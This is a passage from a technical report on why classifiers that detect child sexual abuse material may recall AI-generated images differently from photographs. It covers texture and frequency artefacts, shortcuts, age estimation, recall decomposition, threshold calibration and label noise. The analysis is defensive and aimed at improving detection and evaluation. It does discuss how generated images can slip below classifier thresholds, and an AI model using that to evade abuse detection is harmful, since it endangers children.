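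The method could still help an evaluator who only wanted a cleaner set of photographs. In the Midjourney test, half of the images were generated. Among those the network labelled as photographs, 40% were AI images before rejection and about 11% afterwards. However, the remaining photographs are the ones that were easy for the network to classify, so they may no longer represent the archive. The method would also supply almost no AI images to compare with the photographs.

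*Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* gives more reason for optimism, because it traces many such errors to the threshold. The researchers adjusted the thresholds of nine existing detectors, using about 100 images from the new test set for each. On GenImage, a collection of everyday photographs and images from eight generators, the detectors' average accuracy before the adjustment ranged from 69% to 91%. RINE improved most, from 81.8% to 97.9%. On images from GLIDE alone, its accuracy rose from 53% to 97%. RINE had evidently been scoring GLIDE images differently from photographs before the adjustment, but its threshold was in the wrong place to separate them.

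Calibration cannot help a detector that gives real and generated images the same scores. CNNSpot, an older detector, was 50.2% accurate on images from VQDM before calibration and 51.2% after, little better than guessing.

A hotline could try this approach, because it has thousands of AI images labelled according to their source. But a threshold that fits those images might not fit unlabelled ones from other generators. The researchers also tested a version that needs no labels and instead finds two clusters in the scores. It raised RINE's accuracy to 97.6% on a collection that was half generated images. If only about 1% of a hotline's photograph group were generated, the cluster of generated images might be too small to find.

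Both studies are also limited because their main tests used generators from 2023 or earlier, while hotlines now receive images from much newer ones. *AIGI-26* (2026), a test collection released in November, covers 14 generators from 2025 and 12 from 2026, and notes that existing evaluations have not adequately measured how detectors perform on such recent output. The collections also consist mainly of wholly generated images, so good results on them would not show that a detector can identify a photograph with one altered region.

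For now, a detector's score is better used to choose which images an analyst should re-examine than to replace the label. An evaluator can also avoid much of the problem by using photographs that a hotline assessed before 2022, when realistic image generators were not yet widely available. Those labels would be far more reliable, but older photographs are more likely to be in a developer's training data.

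## How texture, style and artefacts can change a score

Reliable labels would let an evaluator measure a recall gap but not explain it. To explain it, the evaluator would have to trace images through the classifier and find where a generated image starts to produce different numbers from a photograph of the same thing.

### From pixels to a decision

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each colour at each pixel. A photograph and a generated image can look alike to a person and still differ slightly in almost all of these numbers.

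The network's layers convert the pixels into features, a list of perhaps a thousand values that measure patterns in the picture. Early layers mostly respond to edges and fine texture, and later ones to larger structures such as a face or a room. The final layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$z = w \cdot h + b, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

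Here $h$ is the list of features, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. If a photograph has features $h_p$ and a generated image of the same scene has features $h_g$, their totals differ by

$$z_g - z_p = w \cdot (h_g - h_p).$$

The features of a photograph and an AI-generated image can therefore differ a lot without changing the score, as long as the final layer gives little weight to the features that differ. A content classifier may score the two images alike even when a synthetic-image detector, which gives those features more weight, separates them easily.

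A lower total changes the classifier's decision only if it takes the score below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a generated image's total is 1 lower than that of the matching photograph. If the photograph has a total of 4, it scores 0.98 and the generated image scores 0.95, so the classifier flags both. If the photograph has a total of 2.2, it scores 0.90 but the generated image scores 0.77, so the classifier misses the generated image.

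The threshold can also be the main cause of a drop in recall, as it was for some of the synthetic-image detectors in the previous section. In *GenSyn10*, Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) found that one such detector's recall fell from 94.7% to 58.4% on an unfamiliar generator, although it still scored a random image from that generator above a random photograph 99.9% of the time. An evaluator who records only which images a content classifier flagged could not tell a threshold problem from a real loss of ability, so the scores are worth recording too.

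### Texture

*Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025) explains that processing inside a camera leaves patterns in photographs. These come from steps such as compression and demosaicking, which fills in the colours the sensor did not record at each pixel. Generators leave their own patterns, and their images may lack a sensor's random noise. People can also see some differences in texture, such as the airbrushed skin that the IWF noticed in early AI images.

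The best-known evidence that texture affects classifiers comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018), which tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. One test picture combined the shape of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. People mostly go by shape, but a standard network gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and its next two predictions were not cats either. The same type of network learned to rely on shape when trained on a stylised version of ImageNet, so the preference for texture was not built into its design.

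Later tests make it less likely that abuse classifiers rely on texture so heavily that smoother skin could change their scores a lot. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the original test gave the networks more evidence for the wrong answer, because the misleading texture covered the background as well as the object. They instead suppressed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its accuracy each network kept. An older network, ResNet-50, kept 80% of its accuracy with texture suppressed, but only 28% when they disrupted local shape, meaning the outlines of an object's parts. With modern training, the same design kept 62% in the local-shape test, compared with 76% for people.

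*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also criticises the original test. It finds that sensitivity to shape and to texture both contribute to accuracy in open versions of CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests whether recent networks can separate an object from its background. Randomising the textures made no difference to several of them.

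A content classifier built on a recent network would therefore probably not fail just because skin looked too smooth. But these results may not carry over fully, because the tests used everyday objects and reliance on texture varies with the subject. Burgert and colleagues found that networks relied more on colour for medical images and more on texture for satellite and aerial images. Skin also matters more for recognising explicit content than for recognising most everyday objects.

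### Style

Two images of the same scene can also differ in lighting, framing and retouching. Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026), in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, compared 428 photographs with images that four generators made from written descriptions of the photographs. They used CLIP to rate each picture on 168 pairs of opposite descriptions, such as sharp and blurry detail. The generated images had cleaner low-light areas and tidier framing, and looked less like documentary photographs. The average change from a photograph to its generated version, divided by the standard deviation of those changes, was 0.90 for lighting and 0.83 for framing.

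Some of that polish may come from the method, because nothing prompted the generator to reproduce poor lighting if the description did not mention it. CLIP also produced the ratings, and people might have judged the pictures differently. The IWF already sees AI images that are grainy and poorly lit, so an evaluator can't assume that generated CSAM is always more polished than seized photographs.

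Drawings are a much larger change in style. A drawing may have no camera noise, realistic skin or natural lighting, which leaves a classifier mainly with outlines and colour. A low score on a drawing is not always an error, because UK law puts unrealistic images in a separate class and some classifiers may not be designed to detect drawings. Almost all the AI-generated items that the IWF records are realistic, so drawings would hardly affect overall recall on that material. They could matter more on a platform that prohibits them, where results on drawings would need to be reported separately.

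### Artefacts

Some artefacts are visible, such as a malformed hand or a background that makes no sense. Others appear only when software separates an image into frequencies, from low ones, which carry broad changes in brightness, to high ones, which carry fine detail.

The survey *Image Generation Models* (2026) reports that older generators distorted these frequencies when they enlarged a small internal picture to full size. Diffusion models, which most newer systems use, produce images with frequencies closer to those of photographs. *Harnessing Frequency Spectrum Insights for Image Copyright Protection Against Diffusion Models* (2025) compared the frequencies in generated images with those in the training photographs and found similarities above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, except in the finest detail. But *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025) found unusual peaks in the output of every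 generator it examined, with a different pattern for each.

Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, separated such traces from content by using diffusion models to regenerate 1,000 photographs as nearly identical copies. A synthetic-image detector's average score moved from "real" to "generated" while the copies still closely matched the originals. The detector relied mainly on low and middle frequencies, not just on fine detail. Two sets of images can be very similar on average and still have small, consistent differences, so this result is compatible with the high similarity that the copyright study found.

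These traces have remained after the visible flaws disappeared. One of Cozzolino and colleagues' detectors was trained on generated images that all came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. It ranked images from two generators released in November 2025 and January 2026 as more likely to be generated than photographs, almost without error. The older detectors in the previous section did much worse on unfamiliar generators. Cozzolino and colleagues did not run a content classifier on their regenerated copies, so the experiment can't show whether these traces would change its score.

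Altered photographs may carry more of these traces than they appear to. *DiffusionPrint* (2026) notes that when a diffusion model replaces one region of a photograph, it typically rebuilds the whole image from a compressed version. Even the parts that look untouched then have frequencies more like those of generated images. An altered photograph can therefore keep its original scene but lose some of the patterns left by the camera.

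Visible errors are more likely to affect systems that must first find a face or, like Gutfeter and colleagues' detector, a private body part. A network that scores the whole picture can use other evidence. Anatomical errors are now rare in the still images that the IWF assesses, so they would matter most in a test set from 2023 or 2024.

### Shortcuts from seized archives

A network can also succeed on seized photographs for reasons that have little to do with abuse. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many failures of neural networks come from shortcuts, which are rules that work on the usual test images but fail when conditions change.

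A classifier trained on seized archives could learn several shortcuts. For example, if many of the abuse photographs came from old cameras and most of the harmless training images came from new phones, low resolution would help to predict the label. If the final layer added 1 to the total for the look of an old camera, that 1 would be part of the earlier photograph's total of 2.2. A clean generated image of the same scene would total 1.2 and fall below the threshold. Testing on more photographs from the archive would not expose the problem, because most of them would have the same look.

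The bedroom shortcut mentioned earlier would probably have a different effect. Generated images can also show bedrooms, so a classifier that relied on bedrooms might score generated images as highly as photographs, even though a bedroom is not evidence of abuse.

Training a classifier on generated images could introduce a new shortcut. Developers can lawfully collect any number of harmless generated images, but few are legally allowed to hold AI-generated CSAM. If all the generated images in the training data were harmless, the classifier could learn to treat traces of a generator as a sign that an image is safe.

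Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, deliberately trained a network to apply opposite rules to generated images and photographs. They used four recent generators to recreate ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, then trained the network with correct labels for the generated images and reversed labels for the photographs. It misclassified about 0.5% of the generated images and 99.25% of the photographs. The researchers note that normal training would almost never produce such a network, but the result shows that images from current generators contain enough evidence of their origin for a network to treat them differently from photographs.

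Their more general mathematical result is that, if a network is flexible enough, near-perfect performance on one kind of image can't guarantee good performance on another kind that the first doesn't cover, however many images the test includes. Two classifiers that agree on every photograph could still disagree on every generated image. A guarantee is possible if the network's output can't change abruptly between similar images and the two kinds of image are close enough together, but an evaluator would struggle to verify either condition.

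Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 network designs only on generated images of animals, and those that made more errors on other generated images usually made more on photographs too. For one generator, the error rate on generated images accounted for 92% of the variation in the error rate on photographs. This is some reason to expect that a classifier that does well on seized photographs will also be among the better ones on generated images. The correlation doesn't show how large the recall gap would be, because it would be just as strong if every classifier lost ten percentage points.

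### Age estimates on generated faces

An error of a few years can reverse the decision of a system that combines a sexual-content score with an age estimate. Novikov, Vranka and colleagues (2025), in *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?*, used three generators to produce ordinary portraits of people aged 10 to 78, with 12,960 prompts each, and ran two age estimators on the results. For ages 10 to 19, the average error of the estimator they studied most closely ranged from 1.9 to 4.8 years, depending on the generator. Across all ages, its estimates were more than 11 years above the requested age for 3–5% of the portraits from two generators, and more than 11 years below it for 2–3%. Its errors were also more erratic on generated faces than on real ones.

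With a cut-off at 18, an estimate four years too high classifies a 15-year-old as an adult, but still classifies a 9-year-old as a child. Since AI-generated CSAM tends to show younger children, errors of this size might affect a fairly small share of it. But Novikov and colleagues tested no ages below 10, so their figures are weak evidence about those children.

The study also treats the requested age as the true one, so an apparent error could mean either that the estimator misjudged the face or that the generator produced someone older than requested. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) supports the second explanation in many cases. In portraits from eight generators, the researchers often could not visually distinguish people meant to be 10–19 from people meant to be 20–39.

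A person in a wholly generated image has no actual age, so the best available reference is a trained analyst's judgement of how old the person looks. An age estimator might agree with that judgement more often than with the age requested in the prompt. In an altered photograph of a real child, the child's actual age may be known, but the alteration may have changed how old they look, so an evaluator would need to decide which age to use.

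### Why recall could rise

Generated images might instead score higher than photographs. *Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023) found that image-search models tended to rank AI-generated pictures above photographs, even when the generated pictures were no more relevant to the search. The effect appeared in models with different designs and training data. Search models do a different task from abuse classifiers, but both score images by their content.

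Generated images may also be more typical examples of what they show. In Cozzolino and colleagues' experiment, the regenerated copies varied less than the original photographs. If generated CSAM also varies less, fewer of its images may have the awkward angles or poor focus that make some photographs hard to classify.

The effect on recall depends on where the scores lie. Suppose the totals $z$ for the target images follow a bell curve with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the threshold corresponds to a total of $\tau$. Then

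$$\text{recall} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-\tau}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. A classifier with 90% recall on photographs has an average about 1.28 standard deviations above the threshold. If generated images had the same average but a standard deviation 20% smaller, recall would rise to about 95%. With the original spread, raising the average by half a standard deviation would give a recall of 96%, and lowering it by the same amount would give 78%.

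Less variety would lower recall for any group in which the classifier already misses most images. If the group's average score were half a standard deviation below the threshold, the same 20% reduction in spread would lower recall from 31% to 27%. Overall recall could then rise while recall on, say, images of boys fell.

### Whether broad pretraining helps

Developers usually start from a pretrained network, which should make a classifier less dependent on the look of seized photographs. An archive of a few thousand images contains few examples that would correct a shortcut, but a network trained on millions of varied pictures has already had to recognise the same kinds of things in different lighting and from different cameras.

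Khan and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Besides their detectors, they tested 17 content classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and on images of the same ten kinds from three recent generators. The classifiers had not trained on the generated images. The table shows results for five of the classifiers.

| Network | Training data | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on generated images | Drop in points |
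|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 93.66% | 84.73% | 8.93 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet, then CIFAR-10 | 97.70% | 95.57% | 2.13 |
| DenseNet-169 | CIFAR-10 | 94.05% | 85.96% | 8.09 |
| DenseNet-201 | ImageNet, then CIFAR-10 | 96.14% | 94.24% | 1.90 |
| MNASNet | ImageNet, then CIFAR-10 | 81.67% | 74.32% | 7.35 |

All seven networks trained only on CIFAR-10 lost between 7 and 9 points. Of the ten with broader pretraining, all but MNASNet lost between 2 and 4 points. Pretraining may not be the only reason for the difference, because the pretrained networks also processed the images at a larger size, and several had larger designs. The generated images were not copies of the CIFAR-10 photographs, so their content may have been easier or harder to classify. Khan and colleagues had also shrunk the generated images to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes most fine texture.

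Broad pretraining has not always prevented a drop in accuracy. *Premonition* (2024) found that CLIP was substantially less accurate on images from Stable Diffusion than on real images of the same categories. Some of those errors may have occurred because the generator produced the wrong object. In Khan and colleagues' project, one generator sometimes produced a bull when prompted for a bullfrog.

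Pretrained features also contain information about an image's origin. *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (2026) reports that photographs form a compact cluster in CLIP's features, with most generated images outside it. *SSAFE* (2026) found a similar separation in other networks trained on images and text, but largely not in those trained only on images. Cozzolino and colleagues nevertheless got excellent detection from a network trained only on images by training a final layer on its features, so those features did contain information about origin. A content classifier's final layer could use this information too, if origin helped to predict the label in the training data.

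Retraining a classifier on generated images can make it less accurate on photographs. When Khan and colleagues continued training ResNet-50 on generated images alone, its accuracy on them rose to 98.7%, but its accuracy on photographs fell from 93.7% to 52.0%. One of the pretrained networks, ViT-Base/16, kept its 95% accuracy on photographs. A developer who adds AI-generated CSAM to the training data should therefore keep photographs in it and test on both.

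An organisation permitted to hold CSAM could test whether pretraining helps by training two classifiers of the same design on the same archive, one from scratch and one from a broadly pretrained network. It would set their thresholds to give the same false-positive rate, then compare each classifier's recall on photographs with its recall on generated images of similar content. If the gap were clearly smaller for the pretrained classifier, its broader features would be the likely reason. If the gaps were equally large, shortcuts learned from the archive would be a more plausible cause, and more varied training images might help more than a better starting network.

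## Separating the causes of a recall gap

If a classifier finds 90% of the abuse photographs in a test but only 80% of the generated abuse images, the gap could have several causes, each with its own remedy. The generated images may show different content, or similar content with a different look. The classifier's threshold may be wrong for generated images, or the classifier may be worse at telling them from harmless images. Some images may also be wrongly labeled as photographs or as generated.

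### Four kinds of change

Let $x$ be an image, and let $y$ be 1 if the image is CSAM and 0 if it is not. If $s(x)$ is the classifier's score and $t$ the threshold, then

$$\text{recall}=P(s(x)>t\mid y=1),\qquad \text{false-positive rate}=P(s(x)>t\mid y=0).$$

Recall depends on $P(x\mid y=1)$, the distribution of target images, and the false-positive rate depends on $P(x\mid y=0)$, the distribution of all other images. A change in prevalence, $P(y=1)$, alters precision but not recall or the false-positive rate.

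The labelling rule, $P(y\mid x)$, can also change, so that people label the same image differently. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call this annotation shift and warn that correcting it may require relabelling some images. For example, if the Brazilian police benchmark had counted its 108 explicit images of older teenagers and young adults as CSAM, Macedo Neto's recall of 64% would have been between 56% and 68% with the same images and software, depending on how many of the 108 his system had flagged. A fair comparison of photographs with generated images therefore needs one labelling rule for both.

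The recall gap comes from a change in $P(x\mid y=1)$, but the distribution of harmless images, $P(x\mid y=0)$, is changing too. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* treats $P(x\mid y=0)$ as stable, which is reasonable for a synthetic-image detector because its non-target images are photographs. A content classifier's non-target images are all the lawful images people upload, many of which are now generated.

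In August 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for words such as "flood" and "war" (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). Of the 400 resulting posts they examined closely, 43 (11%) contained generated or manipulated material that a viewer could take for real. This figure is a rough guide, because the posts were not a random sample of uploads and the researchers counted only those with clear signs of generation or manipulation. A year earlier, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found far less synthetic imagery in Instagram's search results than in TikTok's.

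Suppose that 20% of a platform's harmless uploads are generated, and that a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless photographs but 0.3% of harmless generated images. Its overall false-positive rate is 0.14%. Among 10 million harmless uploads, it would wrongly flag about 14,000, compared with 10,000 if all the uploads were photographs. A test whose only generated images were CSAM could not reveal this problem, so an evaluator also needs lawful generated images.

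### Composition and appearance

Let $c$ stand for what an image shows, such as the severity of the abuse, the child's apparent age and the type of scene. The distribution of target images then has two parts:

$$P(x\mid y=1)=\sum_c P(c\mid y=1)\,P(x\mid c,\,y=1).$$

The first part, $P(c\mid y=1)$, is the mix of content, and a change in it produces the composition effect. The second, $P(x\mid c,\,y=1)$, describes how images with that content look, and a change in it produces the appearance effect. Castro and colleagues similarly separate a patient's anatomy from the scan, because a new scanner changes the image without changing the anatomy.

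Labour economists have long split wage gaps in this way. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) explains that they divide the difference in average wages between two groups into two parts. The composition effect is the part due to differences in characteristics that might explain wages, and the remainder is the part those differences cannot explain.

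To apply the method to recall, let $w_c$ be the share of photographs with content $c$ and $r_c$ the classifier's recall on them. Let $w'_c$ and $r'_c$ be the same quantities for generated images. Overall recall is $R=\sum_c w_c r_c$ on photographs and $R'=\sum_c w'_c r'_c$ on generated images. Now imagine photographs with the same mix of content as the generated images. Recall on them would be $\sum_c w'_c r_c$, and adding and subtracting this quantity splits the gap in two:

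$$R-R'=\underbrace{\sum_c w'_c\,(r_c-r'_c)}_{\text{appearance effect}}+\underbrace{\sum_c (w_c-w'_c)\,r_c}_{\text{composition effect}}.$$

The recalls in the following example are invented. The severe shares are the IWF's two-year figures for Category A images, as corrected earlier.

| | Photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Share that is severe | 23% | 33% |
| Recall on severe images | 0.95 | 0.90 |
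| Recall on less severe images | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Overall recall | 0.8345 | 0.7660 |

The overall gap is 6.85 percentage points. If the photographs had the same severity mix as the generated images, their recall would be $0.33\times0.95+0.67\times0.80=0.8495$. The appearance effect is therefore a loss of 8.35 points, from 0.8495 to 0.7660. The composition effect is a gain of 1.50 points, because a larger share of the generated images is severe and the classifier has higher recall on severe images. This gain partly offsets the loss, so the overall gap understates the effect of appearance.

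A larger difference in content could hide the loss completely. If 67% of the generated images were severe, overall recall would be about 0.83 on both sets, even though the classifier would be worse on generated images at each level of severity. That mix is realistic for video, since 65% of the AI-generated videos the IWF recorded in 2025 were Category A.

The split also depends on which mix of images the evaluator uses to measure the effect of appearance. With the photographs' mix, the appearance loss is 8.85 points and the composition gain is 2.00. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses the Kitagawa decomposition, a version that reports the interaction between the two effects separately. In this example, it would give an appearance loss of 8.85 points, a composition gain of 1.50 and an interaction of 0.50. The interaction is also a gain because the generated images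 are more often severe, and their appearance reduces recall less on severe images.

A difference of half a point would rarely change a conclusion, but the choice of which recalls to use can reverse the direction of an effect. Suppose recall on severe generated images were 0.65 instead of 0.90. Severe images would then be easier to detect than less severe ones among photographs but harder among generated images. The composition effect would be a gain of 1.50 points if the evaluator used the recalls on photographs, and a loss of 0.50 points if they used the recalls on generated images.

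In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals in real data. They decomposed the difference between men's and women's death rates in 139 subsets of intensive-care patients, using each sex in turn as the reference group. With linear regression, at least one of the two effects changed sign in 27 subsets. With a large pretrained model, this happened in 76, although most of these reversals were not statistically significant. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both versions and caution that averaging them would hide a disagreement. For a content classifier, the version that uses the generated images' mix is probably the more useful headline figure, because it estimates how much recall on that material would improve if appearance made no difference.

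A third option is to compare the two sets on content they share. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give each type of content a weight proportional to $w_c w'_c/(w_c+w'_c)$, which is largest for content that is common in both sets. In the example, 27% of this shared mix is severe. The appearance loss is 8.63 points and the composition gain is 1.78 points, both between the values from the other two versions.

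Cai and colleagues' method is most useful when some content appears in only one set. If a tenth of the generated images showed scenes with no counterpart among the photographs, nobody could measure $r_c$ for those scenes, and the simple formula would not work. Their method measures the appearance effect only on the shared content and puts the classifier's performance on unfamiliar content in a separate term.

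Cai and colleagues usually find the content two datasets share by training a second model to tell the datasets apart and giving most weight to the examples it cannot place confidently. This would work badly here, because a good synthetic-image detector can separate most generated images from photographs by their traces alone. Almost no images would count as shared, even if the two sets showed exactly the same things. However, their method also allows comparisons based on other information about an example. An evaluator could use analysts' records of severity, age and scene, which describe an image's content but not its look.

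Those records limit how far anyone can trust the result, because the measured effect of appearance also includes any content difference the categories miss. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of images of younger children and 70% of images of teenagers, whether the images are photographs or generated. If half the photographs but 80% of the generated images show younger children, recall is 80% on photographs and 86% on generated images. An evaluator who recorded only severity would attribute this six-point difference to appearance, although it comes from age. Finer categories reduce this error but leave fewer images in each, so the test needs a larger sample.

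### A misplaced threshold or a loss of discrimination

Even within one category of content, a classifier's recall can fall because its threshold no longer suits the images, although it is no worse at recognising CSAM. Some synthetic-image detectors have the same threshold problem.

Suppose a classifier's scores for target photographs follow a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. (These scores have not yet been converted to a number between 0 and 1, so they can be negative.) A threshold of 0.72 is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean and gives a recall of 0.90. If the scores for harmless photographs follow a bell curve with mean −2 and the same standard deviation, the false-positive rate at this threshold is 0.33%.

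Now suppose that every generated image, target or harmless, scores 0.5 lower than a comparable photograph. Recall on generated targets falls to 0.78, but their ranking relative to harmless generated images is unchanged because all scores shifted equally. A threshold of 0.22 for generated images would restore recall to 0.90, with the same false-positive rate as on photographs.

The same fall in recall could have other causes. In each row of the table below, generated targets have a mean score of 1.5 and a recall of 0.78 at the original threshold. Only the scores of harmless generated images differ.

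| Mean score of harmless generated images | False-positive rate at 0.72 | False-positive rate at 0.22 | Chance that a random target outscores a random harmless image |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 (all scores fell together) | 0.06% | 0.33% | 99.8% |
| −2.0 (only target scores fell) | 0.33% | 1.3% | 99.3% |
| 0.5 (the scores overlap heavily) | 41% | 61% | 76% |

Lowering the threshold to 0.22 restores recall in all three cases, but the resulting false-positive rates differ greatly. If only the target scores fell, the false-positive rate rises to four times the rate on photographs. If the scores overlap heavily, the classifier flags most harmless generated images, and it needs retraining because no threshold can give both high recall and few false positives. An evaluator needs the scores of both target and harmless generated images to tell these cases apart.

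The table's last column gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures ranking without a threshold. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) developed related measures for classifiers that detect abusive comments, calculating the AUC both within a subgroup and across groups. Applied to images, one of the cross-group measures would compare generated targets with harmless photographs. A low result would mean that many generated targets score below harmless photographs, so no single threshold could suit both generated images and photographs, even if the ranking within each group were perfect.

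Borkan and colleagues also compare the two groups' target images directly. In the first row of the table, a random generated target would outscore a random target photograph only about 36% of the time, which reveals the shift even though the AUC is as high among generated images as among photographs. All their measures can still miss a subgroup whose scores have the same mean but a wider spread, which can lower recall. An evaluator should therefore also report recall at the threshold the platform uses.

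A misplaced threshold has caused this kind of failure in medicine. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect breast cancer and set its threshold on images from one make of scanner. On three other makes, its AUC held up, but the balance between missed cancers and false alarms changed substantially. Sharpening the images to simulate a software update also changed this balance.

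The researchers adjusted the scores from each new scanner to match the distribution of scores from the original one, without knowing which images showed cancer. 250 cases per scanner were enough to do this. On the worst-affected scanner, recall minus the false-positive rate rose from 0.30 to 0.65. It hardly changed on the other two, because the adjustment reduced either missed cancers or false positives and increased the other by about as much.

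Roschewitz and colleagues note that the method works only if prevalence is similar on the old and new scanners and the AUC has not fallen. It would also work poorly on a platform where 1 in 100,000 images is CSAM, because almost all the scores it matched would belong to harmless images. Matching would fix the problem if all generated images scored 0.5 too low. But if only generated CSAM scored too low, the overall distribution would barely change, and the method would correct almost nothing.

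A separate threshold also requires the platform to know which images are generated. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded lawful pictures and videos from ten AI tools to the four platforms, which labelled only 36 of the 59 uploads (61%) as AI-generated. If a platform could apply the lower threshold to only 61% of generated targets, recall in the first case would rise from 0.78 to about 0.85 instead of 0.90. The platform could instead apply the lower threshold, 0.22, to every image. That would raise recall on photographs to 0.96, but the platform would also flag four times as many harmless photographs.

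### Wrong provenance labels

Mislabelled images put some photographs in the generated group and some generated images among the photographs, which makes the two groups more alike. Let $p$ be the share of "generated" labels that are right and $q$ the share of "photograph" labels that are right. If the true recalls are $R$ on photographs and $R'$ on generated images, the evaluator observes

$$R_{\text{obs}}=qR+(1-q)R',\qquad R'_{\text{obs}}=pR'+(1-p)R.$$

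Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$R_{\text{obs}}-R'_{\text{obs}}=(p+q-1)(R-R').$$

With $p=0.98$ and $q=0.90$, the factor is 0.88, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.8. An evaluator who knew $p$ and $q$ could divide the observed gap by 0.88 to recover the true gap. If $p+q=1$, the labels contain no information about origin and the observed gap is zero, whatever the true gap is.

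Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, proved the same relationship for classifiers meant to treat groups of people equally when records of group membership are unreliable. Their result also covers comparisons restricted to the true targets, such as a recall gap. The European Food Safety Authority's *Draft for internal testing Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence* describes a similar effect in epidemiology. Errors in recording who was exposed to something usually make its effect look smaller, provided the errors are equally common among people with and without the disease.

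Both $p$ and $q$ measure how often the labels are right, not the share of generated images that were labelled correctly. *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) likewise defines error rates as the probability that a given label is wrong. In the earlier example, where the IWF missed as many AI-generated images as it labelled, half of the generated images have no label, but $q$ is still about 0.99. If every "generated" label were right, a true 10-point gap would appear as 9.9 points.

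That reassuring result depends on the mislabelled images being typical of the group they belong to, so that the classifier finds unlabelled generated images as often as labelled ones. This fails if the most convincing images go unlabelled and the classifier scores them differently. Rijsbosch and colleagues found signs of such a pattern. Five posts carried a platform's AI label although the researchers, after examining each at length, had judged them unclear or free of signs of generation.

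The observed gap could be larger or smaller than the true one. Suppose recall is 0.90 on photographs and 0.80 on labelled generated images, and that half of the generated images have no label. The evaluator would observe a gap of about 10 points. If convincing images also resemble photographs to the classifier, its recall on the unlabelled half might be 0.90. Recall on all generated images would then be 0.85, and the true gap would be 5 points. If recall on the unlabelled half were 0.60, the true gap would be 20 points. In either case, dividing by $p+q-1$ would barely change the observed gap.

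Selective errors can even create a difference where none exists. *Drug exposure misclassification in pharmacoepidemiology* gives the example of a drug that has no effect on an illness and a trait that doubles the risk of it. If a database records 90% of drug use among people with the trait but 50% among everyone else, the drug appears to raise the risk by 10%.

Using photographs that a hotline assessed before 2022 would bring $q$ close to 1, but it would not restore the missing generated images. An evaluator could still calculate how much those images could change recall. If half of the generated images are unlabelled and recall on them could be anything from 0 to 1, recall on all generated images lies between 0.40 and 0.90, and the true gap is between 0 and 50 points. If only a tenth are unlabelled, recall lies between 0.72 and 0.82, and the gap is between 8 and 18 points. Without a credible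 estimate of the unlabelled share, the evaluator should report the result as recall on images labelled as generated, not on AI-generated CSAM in general.

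## What tests on lawful images have found

Almost all published comparisons of photographs with generated images use lawful substitutes that share some features with CSAM. Researchers measure how a classifier's results change between real and generated images of adult nudity, for example. Applying the findings to CSAM classifiers requires an argument that those classifiers' results would change in a similar way.

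The argument is necessary because every image a CSAM classifier is meant to detect is illegal. Running one on harmless photographs and harmless generated images would measure its false-positive rate on each, but not its recall. To get evidence about recall, an evaluator has to test a classifier whose targets are lawful, test one component of a CSAM system, or choose a harmless concept for a classifier to find.

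Images used in place of CSAM must never sexualise a child or a childlike figure, whether they are photographs, drawings or generated images. Lawful tests can therefore use sexual images of adults and ordinary pictures of children, but never the combination of sexual content and a child that defines CSAM.

### UnsafeBench

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, made the first direct comparison. They searched two public sources with the same 158 terms, covering 11 kinds of unsafe content such as hate, violence and sexual material. The real-world images came from LAION-5B, a huge collection of pictures from web pages. The generated images came from Lexica, a gallery of pictures made mostly with Stable Diffusion. Three of the researchers labelled the 12,932 results and dropped those they could not call safe or unsafe, which left 5,060 real-world and 5,086 generated images, none of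 them CSAM.

They ran eight classifiers on both groups. Five were conventional, and three used vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Seven of the classifiers cover sexual content, and their scores in that category were as follows.

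| Classifier | Training images | F1, real-world | F1, generated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD_Filter (supplied with Stable Diffusion) | Not stated | 0.833 | 0.727 | −0.106 |
| NSFW_Detector | Real-world | 0.783 | 0.678 | −0.105 |
| NudeNet | Real-world | 0.650 | 0.596 | −0.054 |
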